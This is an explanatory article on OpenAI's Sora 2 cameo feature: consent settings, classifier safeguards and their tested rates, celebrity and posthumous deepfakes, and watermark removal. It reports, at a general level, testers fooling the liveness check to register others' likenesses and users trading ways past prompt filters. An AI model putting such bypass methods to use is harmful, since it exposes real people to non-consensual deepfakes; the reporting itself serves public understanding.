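# Cameos in OpenAI's Sora 2: consent-based control of a person's likeness and its limits

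## How did a Sora cameo work, and what could its owner control?

Sora was OpenAI's app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. It opened on 30 September 2025, at first only on iPhones, by invitation, in the United States and Canada. It closed on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Later that year, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company meant to bring it back. The app ran on Sora 2, a model that turns a written description (a prompt) into a video with matching sound and speech. A user typed a prompt, waited a few minutes for a ten-second clip, and could then post it to a scrolling feed much like TikTok's. Other people could "remix" a posted clip by changing its prompt.

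The app's main attraction was the cameo, a reusable likeness of a real person's face and voice. Sora built it from that person's own recording and could then place them in any scene. These videos are deepfakes, meaning synthetic video, images or audio that realistically show a real person doing or saying something they did not. People usually object to deepfakes because the person shown never agreed, so OpenAI made agreement a technical condition for using someone's likeness. In *OpenAI made a TikTok for deepfakes*, a report for The Verge, Field (2025) quoted the company's rule for public figures and everyone else: "if you haven't uploaded a cameo, your likeness can't be used."

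### Recording the face and voice

To create a cameo, a user had to record a short video inside the iPhone app. The journalist Jason Koebler said on KQED that this involved looking left, right and up, then saying three random numbers, such as "44, 85, 73". Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network* reported that the recording produced a "surprisingly good" likeness of the reviewer's face and body, but a voice that sounded right only some of the time.

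The same recording that captured the user's likeness also served to verify their identity, according to OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts Sora 2 AI video generator app with sound and self-insertion* reported that the presenters of the launch livestream spoke of "verification challenges" against impersonation. McKay's *OpenAI launches Sora 2* listed among the company's protections "liveness checks", which test whether a living person is in front of the camera. The random numbers make it harder to pass such a check with old footage. Someone who wants to register a colleague's face may well have old videos of the colleague, but probably none in which the colleague turns their head on command and reads out numbers the app has just chosen.

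The launch post describes no further step, such as comparing the face with a passport. A passport check would add little, because the aim is to protect a person's face and voice, whatever name goes with them. But the design depends heavily on the app's ability to tell a live face from a synthetic one, and TIME later reported that outside testers had fooled the app.

### Choosing who could use it

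The owner then chose who could make videos with the cameo: only me, people I approve, mutuals (users who follow each other), or everyone. "Everyone" meant any Sora user. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley’s hottest new social network* (2025) reported that strangers were abusing that setting within hours of the launch.

The "People I approve" setting requires the owner to decide about each person. Under "Mutuals", an owner who follows somebody back also lets them use the owner's face and voice, even if the owner only wanted to see their videos.

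All four settings control who can use a cameo, and at launch none of them restricted what the videos could show. A friend with permission to use the cameo could show the owner walking a bulldog or being arrested. According to 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits*, owners "initially had almost no control" over what people making videos could do with a cameo. Until OpenAI added written restrictions on content in October, owners could decide in advance only whether to record a cameo and who could use it. Every other control applied after someone had made a video.

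### Seeing, deleting and revoking

A newly generated video was a draft until its maker published it. Owners could view any draft that contained their cameo, including drafts on other people's accounts. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports that owners were also notified when someone used their cameo, but does not specify whether the notification came with the draft or the published post. OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention notifications, only that owners can view videos containing their cameo "at any time".

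Owners could approve people to use their cameo, but they could not require that each video get their approval before it was posted. At OpenAI's press briefing the day before the launch, the Sora team said that owners could see drafts and that a future version might require their approval before posting. Field, who attended, added that this requirement was "not the case yet". The launch post describes viewing, removal and revocation, but no approval step. OpenAI's *Characters*, the company's page about the feature, did not mention one either as of March 2026, a month before the app closed. Axios did write that owners could "approve the usage or delete the video", but it may have been thinking of the "people I approve" setting, or may have used "approve" to mean only leaving a video up.

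Cameo owners had the right to see drafts, but OpenAI's launch documents describe no waiting period between making a draft and posting it, so a friend could publish a clip before the owner saw it.

OpenAI called the owner a "co-owner" of each video that used the cameo. Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora app is real but you'll need an invite* explained that a co-owner could delete the video or stop other people from remixing it. The owner could also revoke a particular person's access to the cameo. Blocking an account was a separate control. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says that a block stops the other person from seeing the user's profile or sending the user direct messages, but its description of blocking does not mention the cameo.

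OpenAI's own posts require some care because the company rewrote them after the launch. Both are dated 30 September 2025 but call cameos "characters", a name that came later. eWeek's *Sora 2 Lets You Put Yourself in an AI-Generated Video*, published the day after the launch, quotes the original wording, "we think cameos will reinforce community", where OpenAI's text now says "characters". *Launching Sora responsibly* also mentions that owners can make their likeness always wear a fedora, an option added in October. The rights to view, remove and revoke date from the launch, since eWeek listed all of them at the time.

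Suppose Ana sets her cameo to "mutuals". She and Ben follow each other, so Ben can write a prompt that puts Ana on stage at a karaoke bar, and Sora makes the video without requiring her approval. Ana finds the draft, dislikes it and deletes it. This removes the video for Ben as well, so he can no longer publish it.

Ana then revokes Ben's access. Sora should now refuse any new prompt from Ben that uses her cameo. Her other mutuals keep their access unless she changes the setting to "only me" or to a list of people she approves.

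Suppose Ben had also published two videos of Ana the week before. In its launch post, OpenAI describes revoking access and removing a video as separate actions, and doesn't suggest that one triggers the other. If they are separate, both videos would stay in the feed after Ana revokes Ben's access, until she deletes each one.

Sora let users download videos, so if Ana deletes the original, copies may remain on Ben's phone, in a group chat or on TikTok. She would have to ask Ben, or the other platform, to take them down. OpenAI tried to prevent copying. Field reported that screen recording was not supposed to work inside the app, though a person could still film the screen with another phone. By March 2026, OpenAI also did not let anyone download a draft containing a cameo. Neither the launch post nor the system card mentions this restriction on drafts, so it may not have existed in the first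 weeks.

### The safeguards around the cameo

Deletion and revocation helped only people who had a cameo. To protect everyone else, OpenAI tried to stop Sora from depicting real people except through cameos. The best record of these measures is OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety document published on launch day that still uses the word "cameo".

Sora was supposed to refuse prompts for videos of public figures unless they had made cameos of themselves and allowed their use. The Verge's *I’ve fallen into Sora’s slippery slop* found this block "pretty zealous" in early tests. OpenAI also restricted uploads of pictures that showed a photorealistic person, and accepted no uploaded video except the cameo recording. The upload limits mattered more for private individuals, because a model cannot draw somebody's neighbour from a name but could animate a photograph of the neighbour without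 a cameo. Users who uploaded media also had to tick boxes promising, among other things, not to depict children or people who had not consented, as the Inquirer reported, but this safeguard relied on users' honesty.

The Sora 2 API, the interface that lets outside software call the model, did not offer cameos. A user in the *Sora 2 API* thread on OpenAI's developer forum posted the company's rules, which said the API would not generate real people and rejected input images containing human faces.

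OpenAI's automatic filters relied largely on classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as "sexual" or "permitted". One set of filters checked the prompt and any accompanying image before generation. Another checked the finished video's frames, a transcript of its audio and a text description of the scene. At this later stage, OpenAI also ran detectors for child sexual abuse material and a "reasoning monitor", an AI model it had trained to apply its content policies. Videos of real people went through additional classifiers for nudity without consent, "racy" material, graphic violence and certain kinds of fraud. OpenAI set stricter thresholds for the public feed than for videos in general. Users could report videos, and OpenAI promised in its launch post that human moderators would handle cases of bullying.

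OpenAI applied stricter rules to minors and barred children under 13 from its products. It tightened the filters for users who seemed to be under 18, limited how others could use their likeness, and restricted contact from adults they did not know. If a classifier detected a possible minor in a cameo recording, OpenAI placed tighter limits on every later video made from that recording, whatever age the account holder had given. Parents could turn off a teenager's direct messages and feed personalisation.

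OpenAI marked the videos as well. Downloaded clips carried a visible watermark, a logo that moved around the picture, which makes it harder to crop out. Some subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive personal plan, could get clips without the watermark, but not clips that showed a real person. Every file also carried C2PA metadata, a standardised, signed record of where the file came from, including that AI made it. An ordinary viewer doesn't see this record, but software that supports the standard can read it and verify the signature. OpenAI kept internal tools for checking whether a video or recording came from Sora.

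Such labels can stop a viewer from mistaking a fake for real footage as long as they stay attached, though Field thought workarounds were "almost inevitable". The labels help much less when someone objects to being shown in a degrading scene at all, because a clip clearly marked as AI can still be humiliating.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

The system card also reports how well the filters performed before launch. OpenAI's testers, including outside specialists who tried to break the safeguards, collected thousands of prompts written to get forbidden material out of the system. OpenAI sorted the prompts by use and policy area and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which tries to carry out whatever the prompt asks. OpenAI then graded the resulting videos, turned them into an automated test, and measured the share of unsafe videos the filters blocked and the share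 of harmless videos they let through.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, using a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |

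The filters would miss 16 of every 1,000 sexual videos that used somebody's likeness and broke the rules, and would wrongly block 24 of every 1,000 harmless videos in the same category. Where no likeness was involved, they would miss about 40 of every 1,000 unsafe videos and wrongly block 38 of every 1,000 harmless ones. So the filters did better on both counts when a likeness was present, as one would hope given the additional classifiers for real people. It is hard to judge how much better, since OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts in each category and a small sample could produce part of the gap by chance.

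The percentages describe the check on finished videos. In the app, the prompt filter would have blocked some requests first, so fewer than 16 in 1,000 such attempts might have succeeded. But the testers could include only the tricks they had thought of, and once the app was open, users could try others as often as they liked.

The figures also don't measure how common abuse was. They are rates for a set of test videos that OpenAI deliberately assembled, and the number of people harmed depends on how often real users tried to make such videos. If 1,000 of a million cameo videos were unsafe sexual content before filtering, 16 would get through at the tested rate. If 10,000 were unsafe, 160 would get through, even though the filter would still be 98.40% effective. The system card doesn't report how many attempts users made, and it could hardly have done so because it was published on launch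 day.

The table also has no category for harassment or impersonation, although OpenAI's usage policies prohibited both and its testers probed the use of likenesses. Cameos are most obviously suited to these abuses, which are difficult for a filter to recognise. For example, a clip might show a woman calmly telling her employer that she has been stealing from the till. It contains no nudity or violence, and the frames and transcript don't show whether she and the maker are sharing a joke or the maker is trying to get her fired. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers", and pointed to its watermarks and metadata as a further protection. To remove the clip, the woman would have had to find it and delete it herself, or report it and wait for a moderator.

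## What happened to people who let everyone use their cameo?

Owners who chose the "everyone" setting had the most to watch for, because any Sora user could put them in a scene and publish it. The best-known cases date from the app's first four weeks. Some of these owners enjoyed the videos strangers made of them and even profited from them, while others found that strangers had put them in sexual videos.

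### Sam Altman

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, let all Sora users use his cameo from the first day. He told TBPN, a live online talk show about technology, that the Sora team had asked his permission before the launch, and that he thought for a second and said "absolutely yes". On launch day, Sources' *OpenAI made AI Vine* called him "inescapable" in the feed.

Gabriel Petersson, who worked on Sora at OpenAI, made the best-known clip. It imitates security-camera footage of a guard catching Altman as he tries to leave a Target store with a boxed graphics card, a chip that AI companies buy in enormous numbers. PC Gamer's *Apparently the most popular clip on OpenAI's new AI video app Sora* (2025) quotes the fake Altman as pleading, "Please, I really need this for Sora inference." (Inference means running a finished model.) According to PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman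 Stealing Content* (2025), Petersson posted on X that he had the most liked video on Sora. He had little competition at that point, since only OpenAI employees had used the app before launch day.

Strangers soon made many more videos of Altman. *Sora 2 Is Generating Videos That Brutally Mock Sam Altman* (Landymore, 2025) describes him as a singing head in a toilet, a patient whose doctor is also Altman, and a tyrant watching contestants fight over "a single bowl of slop". In one clip he steals drawings from Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and shouts "Free art, baby!" In another he watches a herd of Pokémon and hopes that Nintendo won't sue. Both clips mock OpenAI, which artists had long accused of training its models on their work without permission. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* summarised a report by Amanda Silberling of TechCrunch, who noticed how much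 fun users were having with Altman videos that borrowed other people's characters or mocked copyright.

The day after the launch, Altman wrote that watching a feed full of memes of himself was "way less strange" than he had expected, and added, "Not sure what to make of this." About ten days after the launch, he told TBPN that he found the chip-stealing videos funny. He also said that Hollywood celebrities had messaged him on the first day to call him crazy, but that by about the third day they thought he had been smart to get the free publicity.

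OpenAI also used Altman's likeness for publicity. A Sora-made Altman announced the app in its launch video, and Altman shared a slapstick promotional clip in which he and an engineer race to reach the launch on time. When Sora opened in Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam at the end of October, the company posted clips of his cameo speaking local languages, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025).

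Unlike most cameo owners, Altman ran the company that made the app, and even the videos that ridiculed him demonstrated its product.

### Jake Paul and paid licensing

Jake Paul, a YouTuber turned professional boxer, also had a commercial interest in Sora. *Jake Paul and his $65 million fortune are gaining influence* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Paul's venture capital fund had invested in OpenAI and that he had talked with Altman about social media at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Paul later said on a podcast that he had worked with OpenAI's team on the product "for a couple of months" (Rude Vulture, *Jake Paul Advertised OpenAI And Sora, Now He's Complaining About AI Slop*).

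Jake Paul let everyone use his cameo. Users showed him robbing a 7-Eleven, making a scene on an aeroplane and talking to police about a hit-and-run. Most often, they portrayed him as a gay man who loved fashion and makeup. Paul is straight, and in *Jake Paul Invites Users to Fake Him on Sora*, Tangermann saw "undercurrents of homophobia" in the trend. Paul's fiancée, the Dutch speed skater Jutta Leerdam, told him in a video that it wasn't funny and that "people believe it."

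On 8 October, Jake Paul posted a TikTok video in which he gravely complained that fake videos of him were hurting his relationship and his businesses, while clumsily putting on makeup as he did in the fakes. Siegler's *Will a Celebrity Tsunami Hit Sora?* reproduces the speech, which ends with Paul promising to sue everyone who spread "these false narratives". The next day, according to Scientific American's *Jake Paul's Sora Stunt Previews Risks and Rewards of a Deepfake Marketplace*, he announced that he was a "proud OpenAI investor" and that videos using his likeness had drawn more than a billion views in six days.

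The figure of one billion views comes from Paul, and most of those views probably came from outside Sora. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, told TBPN at about the same time that the app was approaching two million weekly users. If those users had accounted for all the views, each would have watched about 500 Paul videos in six days. Siegler pointed out that the total clearly included other networks such as TikTok.

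Paul also called himself "the first celebrity NIL cameo user". NIL, short for name, image and likeness, is the American sports term for deals in which athletes sell the use of their identity. It isn't clear that anybody paid him. While the videos were spreading, Bleacher Report noted that neither Paul nor OpenAI had explained the terms, and Siegler guessed that payment might begin only once Sora made money.

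Scientific American described how a paid market could work. Owners would set a price and rules, such as no nudity, and users would pay for each video, much as a designer pays for a stock photograph. The singer Grimes set a precedent in music in 2023, when she offered to split royalties equally with anyone who made a successful song with an AI version of her voice. Peebles told TBPN that finding a way to pay celebrities and other rights holders was "a top priority". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said users would have to pay for some videos because advertising could not cover the cost of memes made for three friends. But when OpenAI first promised rights holders a share of revenue, it gave no details or dates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists*.

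The investor Mark Cuban benefited without a licence fee by using his cameo's settings to add an advertisement for his pharmacy company, Cost Plus Drugs, to videos that other people made of him.

An open cameo makes commercial sense for someone like Paul, even without payment. *Can OpenAI build a social network?* argued that influencers who depend on "maximum exposure and total shamelessness" have no reason to refuse, since strangers do their work for free. Most people don't earn a living that way. A licence fee would compensate them for the use of their likeness, but it would not make a humiliating video less humiliating, so the licence's rules would matter more than its price.

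### Justine Ezarik

Justine Ezarik, a YouTuber known as iJustine, opened her cameo to everyone within hours of the launch. She wrote on Sora that anyone could use her face to make a video, "so don't abuse it."

Users put her in all kinds of scenes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, an account named "JustineLover" posted a series of clips of her being splattered with sticky white liquid. The sexual meaning is obvious to an adult, though the newspaper's description mentions no nudity. The account later disappeared, presumably because OpenAI removed it.

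Ezarik said in an email that she was glad the account had gone "before it even showed up in my feed". She also said that she monitored the use of her cameo so that she could delete anything that "crosses a line". Even with that monitoring, somebody else dealt with these clips before she saw them. Nothing in the app enforced her request not to abuse the cameo.

### Katie Notopoulos and other harassment

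Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, also let anyone make videos with her cameo. A stranger made one in which she appeared pregnant. When she looked at the stranger's profile, she found "video after video of women with big, pregnant bellies" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which she immediately recognised as fetish content.

A video of a pregnant woman is not in itself sexual, and Notopoulos could tell what this one was for only by looking at the maker's other videos. It would have been much harder for a friend or an automated check to identify the purpose from that clip alone.

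In a letter to OpenAI criticising Sora, the American consumer group Public Citizen described fetish videos of other women who had opted into cameos. Besides pregnancy, the letter lists "inflation" (bodies that swell up), "vore" (people being swallowed) and "giantess" scenes. None of these requires nudity, so a filter that looks for naked bodies could let them all through.

The journalist Taylor Lorenz wrote that her "psychotic stalker" was using Sora to make videos of her, and that it was scary to think what AI was doing to feed the stalker's delusions. Tangermann counted her among people who had never opted in. If so, the stalker must have got around the cameo system. But people with public cameos face a similar danger, because "everyone" includes stalkers, who may want the videos only for private viewing. The cameo's owner can delete a draft, but the stalker may already have watched it.

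### Does an open permission cover every video?

Altman, Paul, Ezarik and Notopoulos all agreed to let strangers depict them, but they could not have agreed to each depiction, because other users had yet to write the prompts. An actor, by contrast, usually reads the script before accepting a part.

People can reasonably accept that uncertainty, as guests do at a comedy roast. Altman and Paul knew that strangers would mock them and expected to gain from it. Users could also avoid the risk by keeping their cameo private or sharing it with a few friends. Willison advised people to think about the danger before turning on any setting that lets strangers reuse their image, and pointed out that they had this choice only because of Sora's "robust opt-in mechanism".

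But accepting mockery is different from accepting sexual use, and Ezarik had asked users not to abuse her cameo. The early adopters also had little idea what to expect, since nobody had yet seen what strangers would do with a public cameo. Real people have at least as much reason to want limits as the owners of fictional characters do. Altman told Stratechery that most of the owners he had spoken to were excited about Sora, but that most also wanted rules, such as a ban on making a character say something offensive.

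Some Sora users had similar objections. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), a study of comments on the app, quotes users who criticized each other for disrespectful videos. "It feels wrong to make people say things they never said," one wrote. The quotations don't show how common this view was, and several are about celebrities or the dead.

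OpenAI could try to enforce such limits with its classifiers, but Willison found it "hard to imagine a classifier" that would protect people from every fetish, because there are so many. Banning specific scenes would also block innocent videos. A ban on pregnant bellies, for example, would stop a couple from announcing their pregnancy with their cameos.

His objection is strongest against a program that judges one clip at a time. Notopoulos recognised the fetish from the maker's profile, and software could look for the same pattern, such as one account putting dozens of unrelated women into nearly identical scenes. This would catch some of the most persistent users, but it would miss an account's first few videos and anyone who spread their requests over several accounts.

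When the classifier failed, the owner could delete the video or narrow the permission. If Notopoulos had limited her cameo to approved people beforehand, the stranger who targeted her could not have used it. This limit was probably an owner's strongest protection against strangers, but it also ended the public participation that the owner had signed up for.

Owners can keep a cameo open to everyone and delete the videos they object to, but they have to check for new ones constantly. If strangers made 500 ten-second clips a day with a popular cameo, the owner would need 83 minutes a day to watch each clip once, and would still have to recognise an unfamiliar fetish when it appeared. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, similarly criticises OpenAI for leaving individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse of a likeness and ask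 for its removal, when the company could have prevented the misuse.

### Did cameos make deepfakes seem harmless?

Critics also worried about the effect on people who only watched the videos. Michigan Public's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025), an NPR report, included the criticism that OpenAI had rebranded deepfakes as a light-hearted toy. The phrase in the title comes from Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former trust and safety manager at TikTok. She feared a "baseline erosion of trust", in which people surrounded by convincing fakes stop believing real footage too. This would help powerful people dismiss genuine evidence against them as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend.

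Tangermann (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Generates Realistic Videos of People Shoplifting*, criticized Petersson's shoplifting clip, calling it tone-deaf for an OpenAI employee to show how easily the company's software could fake a crime. Altman had opened his cameo and could laugh about the clip, but a similar one could frame somebody who had not agreed to it. Viewers who have enjoyed many fake arrests may also hesitate less before making one of a classmate.

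OpenAI responded that people needed to get used to the technology. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Peebles said the company wanted to "co-evolve society with the technology" by releasing it in stages, so that people could see what was possible and work out rules before it became more powerful. On TBPN, he also presented cameos as an improvement on what already existed, describing an actor who, a year earlier, had found "nasty" deepfakes of herself made with freely available models. He said people in Hollywood were "very receptive" once his team explained Sora's controls.

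Peebles argued that cameos were also good for ordinary users, because people who would never want to be influencers could join in when their friends put them in videos. He said that 70% of users were making videos a week and a half after the launch. Altman had told Stratechery the figure was thirty-odd per cent in the first few days, so the two may have counted differently. Both figures are far above the roughly 1% that people in the industry usually quote for social media. A former OpenAI engineer defended the release more bluntly, telling NPR that if OpenAI hadn't released Sora, "someone else would have."

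The engineer may have been right about competitors, but that does not justify how OpenAI presented the feature. Peebles has a better case, because someone who has made a video of a friend on the moon knows from experience that a realistic video may be fake. That knowledge could protect people from fraud, but it is also close to the loss of trust that Soderberg-Rivkin feared, since a viewer who has learned to doubt a fake arrest may also doubt a real one. Neither Peebles nor Soderberg-Rivkin offered measurements of Sora's effect on what people believed, and Leerdam complained that many of Paul's viewers had not learned to doubt at all.

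## Who could be depicted without having agreed?

Altman, Paul, Ezarik and Notopoulos had all recorded cameos and opened them to strangers. OpenAI's rule allowed living people to appear in Sora videos only if they had recorded a cameo. In the app's first weeks, users still made videos of an actor who had never agreed to take part. They also made many videos of dead people, who could not record cameos and were not protected by the rule.

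### Living public figures

During the invitation-only launch, some Sora users generated the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his permission. Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. On 20 October 2025, Cranston, the union and OpenAI published a joint statement with United Talent Agency, Creative Artists Agency and the Association of Talent Agents. The full text appears in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025).

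OpenAI said it regretted what the signatories called "unintentional generations" and had strengthened its safeguards against copying people who had not opted in. It promised to let all artists, performers and other individuals decide whether and how Sora could simulate them, and to respond "expeditiously" to complaints. All the signatories endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress against unauthorised digital replicas. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* adds that OpenAI promised to take down existing material that broke its rules.

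Field had quoted the opt-in rule at the launch, but some journalists later described it as new. CyberScoop's *Advocacy group calls on OpenAI to address Sora 2’s deepfake risks* reported that OpenAI "changed its policy" in October. Since the rule was the same, the change must have been in how well OpenAI enforced it. That is hard to judge from the joint statement, because OpenAI didn't disclose how many videos of Cranston users had made or why its filters had missed them. It also set no deadline for answering complaints. Cranston's case is consistent with The Verge's early finding that the block was strict, since a filter can refuse nearly every famous name and still fail to block videos of one actor.

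By November, OpenAI described the protection more cautiously. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had "multiple guardrails intended to ensure" that nobody could depict a living person who had not uploaded a cameo and consented to its use.

Cranston also had help that most people lack; SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, praised him for going to "his union and his professional representatives". A schoolteacher, for example, has no agent to call OpenAI and would first have to discover that a video existed. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, told NPR that even for the entertainment industry, finding every use of its material wasn't feasible. Private individuals, though, were at greater risk from uploaded photographs and impostors than from prompts that named them.

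### The dead

At launch, OpenAI let users depict historical figures. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025), an NPR report, lists Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X among the figures users put in fake footage.

The videos of Martin Luther King Jr. caused the most anger. Users showed the civil rights leader stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and acting out racial stereotypes. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) described a clip, found by The Washington Post, in which he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. According to Fortune (2025), his daughter Bernice King complained that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way. She had already joined Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, in asking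 people to stop sending them videos of their fathers.

Late on 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop depicting him while the company "strengthens guardrails for historical figures". Engadget took this wording to mean that the block might be temporary. OpenAI also let the estates and authorised representatives of other historical figures ask it to exclude those figures.

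OpenAI did not ban videos of the dead outright, because it saw "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) quotes the sentence, in which the company also wrote that public figures and their families should have the final say over their likenesses.

Those two principles conflict. If families should have control, OpenAI ought to have asked them first, as it did with living people. But if free speech matters more, an heir's objection should not be enough to stop a thoughtful or critical film about King. OpenAI settled on an opt-out system, in which anyone could depict a dead person until someone with authority objected.

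There is a good case for some freedom to depict the dead without consent. Novelists and film-makers have always portrayed them, and heirs may want to suppress a portrayal because it is accurate. A strict consent rule would also exclude people with no identifiable heirs, such as Julius Caesar, even though a clip of him ordering a pizza would probably not hurt anyone.

But audiences know that an actor playing King is an actor, whereas a Sora clip can pass for archive footage. Robin Williams died in 2014, and his daughter was receiving videos of him. OpenAI was also free to refuse to generate such clips, since the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from restriction by the government, not by private companies. A time limit on protection after death would allow depictions of Caesar while still covering Williams. California's law already sets one, giving a celebrity's heirs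 control over the use of the likeness for 70 years after the death, according to Michigan Public.

The opt-out worked best for organised families. King's estate, a company that manages his legacy, could negotiate with OpenAI directly. Other families had to learn about the app and show that they had authority to act. Meanwhile, the videos continued. In November, CyberScoop described videos showing the rappers Tupac Shakur and The Notorious B.I.G. in a wrestling-style feud, and Kennedy joking about the assassination of the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk.

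The block also could not remove videos that people had already saved. Bloomberg Government noted that someone posted, under OpenAI's announcement on X, a fake video of King swearing during his most famous speech.

### Impostors

A cameo also failed to prove consent if an impersonator could record it. Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, tried to register other people's likenesses and got past Sora's identity check within 24 hours. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in the TIME article *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* that the company's researchers succeeded every time they tried to impersonate well-known people, including chief executives and entertainers.

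OpenAI and the testers disagreed about how difficult it was to get past the protections. Ben Colman, Reality Defender's chief executive, said that "any smart 10th grader" could work out which tools to use. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" to do it, and that the company was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse. Colman's business benefits when people worry about deepfakes, and the TIME report doesn't give the number of likenesses tested, but OpenAI did not dispute the result in its reply. Even if the attack took skill, a fraudster or an obsessive stalker might well make the effort. Since the testers chose famous people, their success doesn't show how easily someone could have impersonated a private person.

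A false cameo would do more damage than a single forbidden video, because the impostor would have all the owner's controls. Suppose Ben fools the check and records a cameo of Ana, who has never used Sora. Ben can then open the cameo to everyone, see the drafts, and delete whatever he dislikes. Ana can do none of this, and she isn't notified when a stranger uses her face. The additional filters for real people would still apply to the videos, but Ana would have to find out about the cameo and persuade OpenAI that the face was hers to have it removed.

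Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard, told TIME that platforms like Sora could require users to sign in with verified identification. This would help the authorities trace whoever made a convincing fake, though it would not necessarily prevent one. Users would lose their anonymity, as Heiding acknowledged.

### How users treated the rules

Ordinary users also looked for ways around Sora's filters, and some shared what they found. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Bohui Shen and six co-authors analysed 254 English-language comments on 41 Sora videos. Two of the researchers coded the comments by theme, and the team kept collecting comments until new ones added no new themes.

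They found some commenters trading methods for getting forbidden prompts accepted and others defending the people shown. "Stop using celebrity faces without consent," one wrote. Another objected that "this ain't how you respect the deceased." Others complained that the moderation blocked innocent videos without explanation and left them no way to appeal. That might explain some of the evasion, because a user who thinks a refusal is arbitrary has less reason to respect the next one.

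A sample like this can show that a practice existed, which matters for evasion because anyone who reads a publicly posted method can use it. It can't show how common the practice was. The researchers chose 41 videos with at least ten comments each and excluded very short comments. They also had no access to people who watched without commenting. They write that "many users" enforced ethical norms but give no count to support this.

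The comments don't show how often the tricks worked, either. When the quoted advice names a target, it is about a cartoon series or gory scenes, so it is weak evidence that users could get around the separate protections for real people. We also don't know whether the same users evaded the filters and scolded others. Someone could consistently think that Sora should allow cartoon parodies but refuse to make fake videos of somebody's dead father.

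### Copies outside Sora

Deletion and revocation worked only on OpenAI's own systems. A downloaded video is an ordinary file that still plays after the person in it withdraws consent, so that person could not use OpenAI's controls to remove a copy from TikTok.

The visible watermark was supposed to tell viewers elsewhere that such a file was fake. Within days of the launch, about half a dozen websites offered to remove it. *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* (404 Media, October 2025) describes a test of three of them, each of which produced a clean-looking video within seconds. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this "predictable" because the same thing had happened with earlier AI models. Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, said she had also seen tools that defeated the C2PA metadata.

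A seemingly harmless unmarked clip of a woman proposing to a stranger on the subway got almost five million likes on TikTok. Tobac also showed 404 Media videos of a child begging for bail money and of Sam Altman telling a room that copyright cases had made it impossible to keep OpenAI in business. Altman had agreed to let strangers depict him, but viewers who saw that video without its label could mistake it for news about his company. Someone who agrees to appear in a joke inside Sora has not necessarily agreed to have the same video circulate as if it were real footage.

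Labels don't always help, even when they remain on a video. CyberScoop described fake videos of Americans raging about food benefits during the 2025 government shutdown. Some briefly showed a Sora watermark, but Fox News at first reported the clips as genuine.

Tobac and Farid both still favoured watermarks, which stop less determined people. Tobac also wanted social media companies to check for AI-made video when users upload it. OpenAI could help, since its spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company already used its own tools to identify Sora videos online. However, identifying a video on another company's site would not let OpenAI delete it.

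### Other companies' apps

Permissions set in Sora also did not apply to other companies' video generators. In November 2026, more than six months after Sora closed, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted an AI-generated video on Instagram to advertise Muse, Meta's AI agent for consumers. It shows Wang and Mark Zuckerberg on a video call with Altman, who is dressed as Muse's mascot in a furry hooded suit and face paint. gen-ai.news' *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram* (2026), a summary of a report by The Verge, criticises the clip for lacking a clear label and does not mention any permission from Altman.

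Altman's old cameo settings were irrelevant to Wang's video, whether or not Wang asked him. They were entries in OpenAI's database, and no other company had to check them. Wang could have made the same video even if Altman had set his cameo to "only me" on the first day.

Meta had chosen a very different default that summer for its Muse Image model, which let people generate pictures from public Instagram accounts unless the account holder objected, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*. SAG-AFTRA, Creative Artists Agency and several actors protested, and Meta withdrew the model after three days. During those three days, strangers could still depict someone who had refused to record a cameo if that person had a public Instagram account.

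### What American law offers

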